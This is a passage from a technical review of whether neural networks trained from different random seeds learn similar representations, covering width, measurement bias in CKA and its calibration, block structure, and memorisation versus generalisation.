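Memorisation separates the accounts better, and researchers can force it by assigning the training labels at random. Cao and Yamins's definition doesn't rank this task against the ordinary one, because solving one doesn't solve the other, so the constraint account has to rely on simplicity again. Random labels follow no simple rule, so each network should memorise them in its own way. If shared images and architecture cause most of the similarity, the labels should matter much less. If Braun and colleagues' linear results also apply here, any difference in similarity between networks trained on random labels and those trained on ordinary labels would come from something like the size of the weights rather than from generalisation itself.

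The table sets out the predictions. The researchers state some of them outright, and the others follow from their arguments.

| Condition | Constraint account | Early-shaping account | Residual-difference account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater width | More alike, if larger networks favour simpler solutions; otherwise possibly less | More alike from the start of training | Scores rise, but partly because of the measure |
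| Memorising instead of learning a rule | Clearly less alike | Little change, above all in early layers | Any gap depends on weight size and on the measure, not on generalisation itself |
| Data | More alike with more data and more varied tasks, even if the datasets differ | More alike when the inputs have the same statistics; more of the same data adds little | More data narrows the range of outputs but need not narrow the range of hidden layers |
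| Longer training | More alike for as long as performance improves | A fast early rise, then little change | No fixed direction; hidden layers can drift while outputs stay the same |
| Single units | No match required in general; a match for minimal networks on hard tasks | A match where the architecture favours particular axes | Units may match poorly even where subspace scores are high |

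## Do wider networks end up more alike?

Image classifiers that differ only in seed are usually more similar when they are wider. Morcos and colleagues found this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 at thirteen sizes. The standard version had eleven convolutional layers, with 64 channels in the first and 512 in the last. They changed its size by multiplying the width of every layer by the same factor, from 0.25 to 7, so the last layer had between 128 and 3,584 channels. At each size they trained five networks with different seeds for 100 epochs and measured the PWCCA distance within each of the ten pairs.

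CCA scores depend on how many units are compared, so Morcos and colleagues drew 128 random channels from the final layer of every network. This was the whole layer in the smallest networks and one channel in 28 in the largest. A sample of this size misses more of what a larger layer represents, so sampling should, if anything, make large networks look less alike than they are. It also removes the most obvious artefact, which is that the similarity expected by chance grows with width. The drawback is that the result covers only the final layer.

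As the networks got wider, the distance fell and test accuracy rose. Across pairs, the correlation between the two was −0.96. The distances came from training images alone, so Morcos and colleagues suggested that the similarity between networks trained from a few seeds might predict test accuracy without held-out data. The correlation is weaker evidence of a causal link than it looks, because only width changed between the groups, and any two quantities that move steadily with width will correlate strongly.

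Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test a year later, using CKA on every layer. They compared ten networks, each with eight convolutional layers of equal width, on the CIFAR-10 test images. As width increased, CKA between networks trained from different seeds approached 1, and the early layers approached it at smaller widths than the later ones. They compared whole layers rather than samples of equal size, so part of this rise may come from the similarity expected by chance, which also grows with width.

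### Lucky subnetworks and the infinite-width limit

Morcos and colleagues give two reasons for expecting their result. One is based on the lottery ticket hypothesis. A large trained network can often lose as many as 90% of its weights without much harm, yet a small network trained from scratch does worse than the compressed one. The hypothesis tries to explain this by proposing that a large network is likely to contain a small subnetwork that happened to start from favourable weights, and that training succeeds because of this subnetwork. Larger networks contain more subnetworks, so two of them should be more likely to contain the same favourable one.

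The last step is doubtful because a larger network also has room for many different lucky subnetworks, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why two seeds should lead to the same one. The experiment tests the idea only indirectly, since it didn't identify any subnetworks.

The other reason is that each unit in an untrained, infinitely wide layer behaves like an independent draw from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Two layers with enough draws from the same distribution will span the same functions, so the CCA distance between them should fall to zero.

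This argument does not fit the experiment exactly. A sample of 128 channels has 128 draws even when the layer has 3,584 channels, so the sampling error is the same at every width. But the distribution that the draws come from can change with width. It depends on the seed, because the random weights of the earlier layers affect what the last layer receives, and this dependence is much weaker in a wide network than in a narrow one. The measured distance should therefore fall with width but level off above zero because of the sampling error.

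### Why averaging removes differences between seeds

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, work the argument out in detail. They start with a single layer whose $d$ units have weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_d$, drawn independently from one distribution $\pi$. The layer's kernel is the dot product of its responses to two inputs, divided by the number of units:

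$$\hat k(x,x')=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x'\rangle)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E_{w\sim\pi}\big[\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle w,x'\rangle)\big]\quad\text{as } d\to\infty .$$

The left-hand side is an average over a random sample of units. As the width $d$ grows, the law of large numbers implies that this average approaches the average over the whole distribution, which is the same for every seed. The variance of the sample average shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, so the typical gap between two seeds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ and halves when the width quadruples.

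The kernels for all pairs of inputs make up the table $XX^\top$, up to centring and scale, so the CKA and Procrustes scores of two such layers approach 1. Individual units don't converge, because each remains a separate random draw. The differences between the draws appear as a random rotation of the whole layer. By this argument, width should raise subspace-level similarity, but not necessarily the similarity of single units.

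Deeper layers need an extra assumption, because each seed hands the second layer a differently rotated version of the first. If the second layer's weights came from one fixed distribution regardless of that rotation, the two networks would respond differently to the same image. Guth and colleagues assume that training rotates the weights along with their inputs. Rotating both leaves every weighted sum unchanged,

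$$\langle Aw,\,A\phi(x)\rangle=\langle w,\,\phi(x)\rangle ,$$

so the averaging argument applies again at the second layer, and then at the third. Under this assumption they prove that the kernels converge at every layer.

They tested the prediction on trained networks whose widths spanned a 64-fold range. For each layer, they found the rotation that brought it closest to the same layer of a wide reference network and measured the remaining error. They chose the rotation on training images and measured the error on test images, so overfitting the rotation can't explain a low error. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 with fixed spatial filters, which learned only how to combine channels, the error fell with width at every layer. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network trained on the harder ImageNet task, the error fell at most layers, but the last few hadn't converged even at the greatest width,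 where their error was still about as large as the activations themselves.

Guth and colleagues also found that, in a smaller CIFAR-10 network with layers of about 128 units, roughly 30 directions in a layer's weights accounted for almost all of the classification accuracy. After rotation, these directions were the same across networks trained from different seeds. The remaining directions still looked like random initial weights.

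### Wide networks that learn and wide networks that barely change

Wide networks can be alike without having learned the same features. Under the usual scaling rules for the infinite-width limit, each weight moves so little during training that the hidden layers keep their initial kernels. Researchers call this the lazy regime. Two such networks would have nearly identical kernels, but only because neither had learned any features. The Gaussian-process limit that Morcos and colleagues cite describes untrained layers, so on its own it can't show that wide networks learn the same things.

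In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) studied wide networks that do change their features. They used the maximal update parameterisation, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the width so that hidden layers keep learning however wide they become. Theory predicts that sufficiently wide networks of this kind also share their kernels. Their units should again behave like independent draws from one distribution, which training changes but which doesn't depend on the seed.

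The image networks, trained on CIFAR-5m, a five-million-image version of CIFAR-10, behaved much as the theory predicts. Before training, the weighted sums that enter the nonlinear function followed a bell curve. After training, they followed a clearly different distribution that was almost the same at all large widths, so the features had changed in the same way across these widths. As width grew, the networks' CKA with the widest network approached 1. In transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the attention matrices, which record how strongly each token draws on the others, also became nearly identical.

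The width needed depends on the task. A width of 128 channels was enough for one pass through CIFAR-5m. ImageNet required about 512 channels for four passes, and the Wikipedia text required a width of about 4,000 for one pass. These are practical sizes, since GPT-3 has a width of 12,288.

Most of these comparisons are between networks of different widths, and Vyas and colleagues averaged some of the kernels over several seeds before comparing them. Their direct evidence about seeds concerns the networks' outputs, whose variance across seeds fell in inverse proportion to width, as expected from averaging over units.

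Random variation between seeds was the smaller part of the difference between narrow and wide networks. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes most of this variation, but the ensemble still performed worse than a single wide network. Vyas and colleagues call the remaining gap the bias of narrower width, a systematic difference from wide networks that narrow networks share across seeds.

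Kornblith and colleagues had already seen what looks like the same effect in hidden layers. Their networks were generally more similar to others of the same width than to the widest network they trained. Random variation alone should produce the opposite pattern, because two narrow networks each add their own noise, while a very wide network adds hardly any. Narrow networks must therefore share something that wide ones lack. Two narrow networks can resemble each other partly because they have the same limitations. This kind of similarity is missing from the constraint account, in which small networks are scattered approximations to one best solution.

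Networks of different widths agree less as training gets longer and tasks get harder. On ImageNet and on text, they had the same loss at first, then the narrower ones fell behind, starting with the narrowest. Repeating the data also reduced agreement. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many epochs on 200,000 images, differences in training loss persisted even at the largest widths, although test performance still converged. With 50,000 images and half of the labels wrong, the variance between seeds was much larger, and some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones.

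Vyas and colleagues add that their results hold for a fixed training time. They make no claim about what happens when training time and width grow together, as they do when a developer uses more compute to increase both. According to the averaging argument, greater width makes networks more alike, but longer training works against this, and these experiments don't show which effect is larger.

### Layers that become less alike

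Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found an exception to the trend in some of the largest networks they tested. They trained ResNets, image networks with shortcut connections that carry activations past some layers, at up to ten times the standard width and with up to 164 layers. To compare representations, they trained each design on CIFAR-10 with ten different seeds. In the very wide and very deep networks, a long run of consecutive layers had almost the same representation. They call this the block structure because it appears as a bright square in a plot of CKA between all pairs of layers. It appeared in every seed, but the representations inside the block differed greatly between seeds. Layers outside the block still showed some similarity across seeds.

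CKA is sensitive to this because high-variance directions dominate its score. When a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance in each layer, CKA reduces to $\langle u^X_1,u^Y_1\rangle^2$, where $u^X_1$ and $u^Y_1$ are the layers' first principal components (their directions of greatest variance, scaled to length one). Layers inside the block had such a dominant component and passed it from one to the next, so layers of the same network scored close to 1. Networks trained from different seeds had different dominant components, so their layers scored low when compared with each other. This low score doesn't rule out agreement in the many low-variance directions.

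The dominant component seems to have little to do with recognising objects. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces it to certain dominant images. For a given seed, these images have similar background colours, but the colours differ between seeds.

The layers in the block, where wide networks trained from different seeds disagreed most, also contributed little to the task. Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations, and accuracy hardly improved from the start of the block to the end. They could remove parts of the network's middle stage, where much of the block lay, with little loss of accuracy.

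Block structure depends on the size of the network relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on only a fraction of CIFAR-10, narrower networks developed it too. Vyas and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated a small dataset many times. In both cases, extra width reduced agreement once capacity was large compared with the data. This may also explain why Kornblith and colleagues saw no such exception with the same dataset and measure as Nguyen and colleagues, since their networks had only eight convolutional layers and so less capacity at a given width.

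### Width or accuracy?

Wider networks are usually more accurate, so their greater similarity might be due to accuracy rather than width. Under the constraint account, networks of equal accuracy should be about equally alike unless the wider ones are also simpler. If the similarity comes from averaging over units, wider networks should be more alike even when their accuracy is the same.

High accuracy alone doesn't make networks alike. In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 CIFAR-10 networks of one size with various learning rates and compared their eighth layers. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates, with one cluster very unlike the other four. Yet all the networks reached a similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy. Similarly, the standard-width 38-layer ResNet had matching layers across seeds at 93.8% accuracy, while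 the widest ResNets reached about 96% but could still differ across seeds in all the layers of their block structure.

Nielsen and colleagues partly controlled for accuracy in a synthetic experiment. The inputs were random points in the plane, labelled by their direction from the centre so that each class occupied two opposite slices. The networks had three fully connected layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units, followed by a two-unit representation layer. At each width, they trained networks from 20 seeds and kept only those above 90% accuracy. With six classes, 16 networks passed at the smallest width and all 20 at the largest.

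Wider networks had more similar outputs, as measured by the log-likelihood variance distance, and more similar representations. The results also varied less across pairs of seeds. The compared layer had two units in every network, so its size can't have raised the score. In that respect, this is a cleaner test than those on CIFAR-10. Dropping the failed seeds probably removed some of the most unusual narrow networks, which would understate the effect of width. But the 90% threshold only set a minimum, so the wide networks may still have been more accurate than the narrow ones that passed. The task, which had two-dimensional inputs, is also very different from practical ones.

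The effect of width is better tested where accuracy has stopped rising. In the ResNets of Nguyen and colleagues, going from eight to ten times the standard width changed CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points at any of four depths. They didn't track similarity between seeds in the same detail over that range. They did compare wide networks with deep ones of similar accuracy, and found that layers outside the block structure matched layers at about the same relative depth in the other network, while the block structure was unique to each network. A gap in accuracy therefore can't explain why the block structures differ, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

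The results on CIFAR-5m come closest to separating the effect of width from that of better performance. Beyond 128 channels, the loss barely improved with width, yet the differences between the networks' outputs kept shrinking. Width therefore seems to reduce variation even when performance hardly changes, and the inverse relation between width and seed variance fits averaging better than a shrinking set of good solutions. The missing experiment would compare the hidden layers of networks trained from several seeds at several widths, with accuracy held equal. It would also include untrained networks of each width, to show how much of the similarity existed before training. Kornblith and colleagues compared untrained networks, but not over a range of widths.

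### Width in transformers

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, while the largest current models are transformers. Vyas and colleagues varied the width of their transformers but mainly compared them with the widest one. Kornblith and colleagues compared ten seeds of a translation transformer, all of the same width. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the outputs of larger language models converged again more quickly late in training, but it varied overall model size and didn't compare hidden layers. No study seems to have compared transformers' hidden layers across seeds while varying only width.

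A related experiment suggests that more width can make individual features less likely to match. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares autoencoders trained from different seeds at three dictionary widths. With 512 features, 91.8% had a match in the other seed's autoencoder. The share fell to 87.0% with 4,096 features and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest dictionary also used 64 features per input instead of 32.

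The number of matched features still rose, from 470 to 17,856, though the larger dictionary also had thousands of features that appeared with only one seed. The seeds in this experiment are the autoencoder's, so the result doesn't show how two separately trained language models would compare. It does show that two networks can have more features in common even as the share of matching features falls.

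## Does the trend with size survive correction for measurement bias?

Huh and colleagues did much to popularize the idea that larger models grow more alike. The models they compared differ in far more than their seed. They counted how many of 19 classification tasks each of their 78 image models could solve, counting a task as solved if the model scored at least 80% as well as the best model. They then grouped the models by this count and measured nearest-neighbour overlap within each group, using the ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 photographs. Overlap was highest among the models that solved the most tasks.

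The groups differed in training data as well as ability. Forty-nine of the models were small ResNet-18s, each trained on its own dataset, and some of these datasets consisted of synthetic images. The weaker models may have been less alike simply because they had learned from different kinds of images.

Huh and colleagues then compared language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with image models of various sizes, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest overlap. The better a language model was at predicting web text, the more it overlapped with the image models, and the relation was roughly linear. The highest overlap was 0.16, on a scale where chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement would give 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means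 weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first used CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. The paper prefers nearest neighbours because CKA also depends on how far apart two models place unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and that distance may not matter. This argument is reasonable, but the trend still depended on the choice of measure from the start. It also became less clear as the number of neighbours increased.

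### Chance similarity grows with width

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of the apparent convergence is an artefact of measurement. Wide layers get high scores on many measures even when they have nothing in common.

To see why, take two unrelated layers with $d_x$ and $d_y$ units and record their responses to $n$ inputs. Suppose that all units are independent and have variance 1. The true covariance between any unit of one layer and any unit of the other is then zero. The covariance $\tilde C_{ab}$ measured on $n$ inputs misses zero by a random amount, with variance $1/(n-1)$. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling, and there are $d_xd_y$ pairs of units, so

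$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde C\|_F^2=\sum_{a,b}\mathbb E\big[\tilde C_{ab}^2\big]=\frac{d_x\,d_y}{n-1}.$$

Linear CKA divides this sum by $\|\tilde\Sigma_X\|_F\,\|\tilde\Sigma_Y\|_F$, where $\tilde\Sigma_X$ is the table of measured covariances among the units of $X$ and $\tilde\Sigma_Y$ the same table for $Y$. Let both layers have width $d$. The $d$ diagonal entries of $\tilde\Sigma_X$ are close to 1 and contribute about $d$ to its sum of squares. The other entries, of which there are nearly $d^2$, contribute about $1/(n-1)$ each. Writing $r=d/(n-1)$, the numerator of CKA is $dr$ and the denominator is about $d+dr$, so

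$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{dr}{d+dr}=\frac{r}{1+r}.$$

With 1,025 inputs, two unrelated layers of 128 units score about 0.11. The chance score rises to 0.50 at 1,024 units and 0.89 at 8,192. Huh and colleagues used almost exactly this many inputs, and the models in their language–vision comparison had from about a fifth to eight times as many units per layer as there were inputs.

Real layers have a lower chance baseline than this, because their units are correlated. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the average CKA after a random re-pairing of the inputs, for any two layers:

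$$\mathbb E\,[\text{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{D_XD_Y}}{n-1},\qquad D=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are a layer's variances along its principal directions. $D$ is the layer's effective dimension. It equals $m$ if the variance is spread evenly over $m$ directions, and it is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. Two layers of 8,192 units with an effective dimension of 50 would score only about 0.05 by chance on 1,025 inputs. For independent Gaussian units, $D$ is about $d/(1+r)$, which gives the approximation above.

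Width also inflates CKA between layers that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of layers whose true CKA, on unlimited inputs, is $\rho^2$ for any chosen $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the width grows, the measured CKA approaches 1 whatever $\rho$ is. With many more independent units than inputs, a layer's responses to any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, so each layer's table of dot products is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the two layers' tables look alike.

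The Procrustes score has a similar bias, but nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't, because its chance baseline of $k/(n-1)$ depends only on the number of neighbours $k$ and the number of inputs $n$.

### The best of many layer pairs

Keeping only the best-matching layers adds another bias. Two models with $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers offer $M=L_AL_B$ comparisons, and the highest of many random scores tends to exceed their average. If chance scores have mean $\mu$ and their upper tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, Gröger and colleagues show that

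$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\ell,\ell'}s_{\ell\ell'}\Big]\le\mu+C\,\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$$

for a constant $C$. This is an upper limit, and neighbouring layers are so similar that they count as fewer separate comparisons. But the bias grows with depth, and larger models are usually both deeper and wider. When Gröger and colleagues simulated models made of pure noise, the highest CKA between two of them was clearly greater with 128 layers each than with two.

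Their correction for both biases is to shuffle the inputs. They keep the responses of one model in order, randomly reorder the inputs of the other, and recompute the score. Each picture is now paired with the wrong caption, so any remaining similarity is due to chance. They repeat this a few hundred times, applying the same reordering to every layer and keeping the best layer pair each time, exactly as in the real comparison. The threshold $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores and the real one taken together. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

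$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right).$$

Calibration can reverse the order of two pairs of models. For example, a raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.11 becomes 0.55, while a raw CKA of 0.90 with a threshold of 0.89 becomes 0.09. If two models are unrelated, their calibrated score has at most a 5% chance of exceeding zero. This guarantee holds for any measure and any rule for choosing layers, as long as the inputs are interchangeable. Inputs that come in related groups may not meet this condition.

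### What remains of the trend

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 12 language models and 17 image models from the original comparison, which make 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation, raw scores | Correlation, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA, which corrects for the finite number of inputs by formula | 0.65 | −0.01 |
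| Procrustes score (48 of the pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Calibration therefore casts doubt on the growth in whole-layer similarity, but not on the similarity itself. Gröger and colleagues say that the growth largely disappears, which is a somewhat stronger claim than a correlation of 0.45 suggests. However, a correlation shows only how consistently a score rises, not how steeply.

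They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The distances between neighbours don't seem to match across models. A version of CKA that counted only inputs very close to each other fell to chance level for most pairs after calibration. Comparisons between language models and video models showed the same contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap.

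### Replies to the calibration

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that the contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap combines two differences. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all inputs and depends on distances. The paper separates these properties with a measure that covers all inputs but ignores exact distances. For each model, it links the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects them all with the least total length, and then counts the links that two models share. After the same calibration, this overlap still rose with capability.

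The trend flattened when the shared links also had to have similar lengths. Each link counted for

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_X-\log \tilde d_Y|}{\tau_d}\right),$$

where $\tilde d_X$ and $\tilde d_Y$ are its lengths in the two models, relative to the typical long distance in each, and $\tau_d$ sets the tolerance. The same happened with neighbour overlap, so the demand for matching distances appears to matter more than the scale of the comparison. The demand was severe, however. At the setting that the paper calls moderate, $\tau_d=0.01$, a link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a perfect match. A trend could flatten under such a rule even if distances were slowly becoming more similar.

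The tree also contains less global information than it seems to. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those that language and image models shared. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but it isn't established that their number grows with model size.

*From Plato to Aristotle* also challenges the calibration. After shuffling, the highest score usually comes from the layers with the highest chance baseline, which may not be the layers that match best on the real inputs. For example, if a small model's best match is 0.30 and the highest baseline among its layers is 0.10, its calibrated score is about 0.22. A larger model with a better match of 0.40 would get a lower calibrated score, about 0.14, if one of its other layers had a baseline of 0.30.

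Calibrating the maximum CKA across layers changed its rank correlation with language model size from 0.89 to −0.02 in the BLOOMZ family, from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, and from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. The trend persisted in Pythia because raw scores rose faster than the calibration threshold. With a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend had the same sign before and after calibration in all four families. Whole-layer similarity may therefore still grow with model size, and the loss of the trend is partly due to how layers were chosen.

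This reanalysis included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Contrary to the paper's prediction, calibrating each layer pair separately before taking the maximum reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88. The two groups' results for unbiased CKA are also hard to reconcile. Gröger and colleagues found that its correlation with capability vanished after calibration, but in the reanalysis its trend with size changed by 0.06 or less within each of the four families. The difference may arise because Gröger and colleagues pooled the families.

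Even neighbour overlap is sensitive to small choices in how activations are prepared. Transformers have a few extremely large activations, which Huh and colleagues clipped before measuring distances. With clipping, the chance-corrected trends at the middle layer of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When each input's activations were only scaled to the same length, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. Correcting for chance doesn't show which preparation is right.

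The measured overlap also depends on the number of test inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that the overlap between language and image models collapses on much larger test sets if the number of neighbours stays fixed, and that newer language models don't follow the reported trend. At least part of the collapse occurs because the nearest neighbours in a larger test set are much closer to each other, so matching them requires finer agreement. In a smaller test in *From Plato to Aristotle*, overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. But chance overlap fell even faster, so the ratio of measured overlap to chance rose from a little over 2 to about 14. Scores stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set.

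The trend's absence in newer language models is a bigger problem for the hypothesis, because a larger test set doesn't explain it. However, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues found in *The Platonic Universe* that neighbour overlap generally rose with capacity among models applied to astronomical images and spectra.

### Similarity that comes from the test images

Shuffling removes only the similarity that remains when the inputs no longer correspond. If two networks both preserve obvious structure in the test images, the corrected score still includes that similarity, even if the networks learned nothing in common. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* reports moderate CKA between different architectures even on tasks where they all performed near chance. Those scores could come from regularities in the data, but not from shared solutions to the tasks.

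Categories are a particularly strong regularity. *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026), based on winning entries to a competition on representational alignment, argues that CKA combines agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and that the categories dominate when the test images span many of them. A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose two networks arrange ten categories in exactly the same way, along nine directions with variance 10 each. Their responses to individual images within a category are unrelated and occupy 90 further directions with variance 1 each. Half of each network's variance is then unrelated to the other network, yet CKA is

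$$\frac{9\cdot10^2}{9\cdot10^2+90\cdot1^2}\approx0.91 .$$

If all the test images came from a single category, only the unrelated half would be left, and CKA would be zero, apart from chance. *Dogs aren't Cars* similarly tested only on dog breeds, which exposed disagreements between architectures that the category signal had hidden.

In the same work, the image models most alike under CKA were those with the lowest capacity, the opposite of what Huh and colleagues predict. The proposed explanation is that small models lack the capacity for distinctive representations and rely on the category structure that any competent classifier learns. The width bias is an unlikely cause, because it is smallest for narrow layers, which small models usually have. However, the finding depends on CKA, which *Dogs aren't Cars* criticises, and the models differed in architecture as well as capacity. The finding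 shows that high CKA can accompany low capacity, but not whether small networks would also be the most alike in their responses to individual images.

### What carries over to networks that differ only in seed

Each of the 204 pairs consists of a language model and an image model, which differ in architecture, training data and kind of input, so none is a cross-seed comparison. The trend in neighbour overlap means that more capable language models are closer to image models, but it doesn't show that two large language models trained from different seeds are closer to each other than two small ones. The loss of the CKA trend doesn't carry over to cross-seed comparisons either. Captions leave out much of what pictures show, so the real similarity is low and the chance baseline makes up a large part of the score. Networks that differ only in seed have much more in common, and researchers can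 compare each layer with its counterpart, which avoids the bias from choosing the best layer pair.

A small test in *From Plato to Aristotle* suggests that neighbour overlap falls much less between models trained from different seeds than between language and vision models as the test set grows. For four pairs of Pythia language models with 410 million parameters, which differed in seed, the typical rate of decline implies a loss of about 4% as the test set grew from 256 inputs to 16,384, compared with more than 90% for language–vision pairs. The Pythia models' representations were therefore similar in their fine distinctions as well as their coarse ones. All of the models were the same size, so the test doesn't show whether this similarity grows with width.

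The bias in CKA applies here too, because it depends only on the effective dimension of the layers and the number of inputs. It may account for part of the rise with width that Kornblith and colleagues measured, since CKA also approaches 1 for layers with less in common when the layers are wide enough and the inputs few enough. Repeating the comparison with calibrated scores or unbiased CKA would show how much of the rise is real.

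The bias can't easily explain the 2018 result of Morcos and colleagues, in which PWCCA distance fell as networks got wider. CCA rescales every direction to the same variance, so its chance baseline follows a different rule. For two unrelated layers of $p$ units each, the average squared canonical correlation is

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2\right]=\frac{p}{n-1}.$$

Morcos and colleagues sampled 128 channels at every width, so $p$ was always 128, and each channel had one value per image. A typical chance correlation would be about 0.05 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and about 0.36 on 1,000 images. Using fewer images would raise the baseline and compress the differences between networks, but as long as every width was tested on the same number of images, the baseline would be the same for all of them and couldn't produce a trend. Morcos and colleagues also always compared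 the final layer with its counterpart instead of searching for the best layer pair.

PWCCA gives more weight to directions that overlap strongly with the original units, so its score could also rise with width even if the individual correlations stayed the same. This could happen if the variance in wider networks is concentrated in fewer directions, and those directions are the ones that match best. Reporting the unweighted correlations at each width would rule this out.

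## Does learning a general rule make networks more alike than memorising?

The wider networks were more similar across seeds, but they also had higher test accuracy, so the similarity may come from generalising rather than from width. One way to check is to train on shuffled labels, which networks can fit only by memorising.

Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five on the same images with shuffled labels. All five memorising networks received the same shuffled labels, so they differed only in seed. Both groups reached almost zero training loss. Morcos and colleagues then measured the PWCCA distance at each layer on the training images, both within each group and between the groups.

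In the early layers, all pairs of networks were about equally similar, including pairs with one network from each group. In the later layers, the generalising networks were clearly more alike than the memorising ones, although they still differed considerably. The memorising networks were as different from each other as from the generalising networks. On the training images, the output layers were nearly identical within each group, because every network gave the required answer with near certainty. On test images, only the generalising networks had similar outputs.

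Both groups had the same architecture and saw the same images, so chance similarity can't explain the gap in the later layers. PWCCA's weighting doesn't explain it either, since SVCCA and plain CCA showed the same broad pattern. Plain CCA did not, however, detect that the generalising networks became more alike again in the last two layers.

The equal distances are harder to interpret. Morcos and colleagues take them to mean that memorising networks are as diverse as networks trained on entirely different labels. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that the PWCCA distance between a layer and its counterpart in a network trained from another seed can be larger than the distance between that layer and any other layer in its own network. If changing the seed alone produces such large distances, PWCCA may have little ability to detect something that two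 memorising networks share and a generalising network lacks.

The results for the early layers fit the early-shaping account. The results for the later layers are hard to reconcile with it, because the two groups had the same images and architecture and differed only in their labels.

### Predictions on new images

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, used more networks to study the disagreement on unseen images. They trained 20 convolutional networks on each of three versions of CIFAR-10. The first had the true labels, the second had a single fixed set of random labels, and the third kept the original labels but replaced every photograph with random pixels. Networks trained on the same version differed only in their initial weights.

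For each image, Attri and Guth compared the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$ that the $M=20$ networks gave to the ten classes, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),\qquad \bar p=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m .$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty and is scaled to run from 0 for a fully confident prediction to 10 for one that spreads probability evenly over the classes. The divergence is 0 when all networks give the same probabilities. Twenty fully confident networks that each picked a class at random would have a divergence of about 8.9 on average.

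Networks trained on true labels disagreed little throughout training, on both training and test images. Networks trained on random labels diverged for a while as they memorised, then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Across seeds, the label they chose for a test image was spread evenly over the ten classes, so two of these networks would agree on only about one test image in ten. This rules out the possibility that every network gives a test image the label of the most similar training image, with all networks judging similarity in the same way.

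Disagreement was even higher with random pixels, where it closely followed the level expected if the networks chose independently. With random labels, it stayed somewhat below that level. The photographs may have given the networks trained on random labels something in common, but the evidence is weak. The expected level assumes that all networks are equally confident, and Attri and Guth don't treat it as a statistical test.

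### A shared order of learning

Networks that generalise also agree before training ends. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and recorded, after each epoch, what share of the copies classified each image correctly. Within a few epochs, most images were classified correctly by either nearly all the copies or almost none. If the copies had learned the images in unrelated orders, about half of them would have classified a typical image correctly at 50% accuracy. As accuracy rose, the copies learned the remaining images in much the same order.

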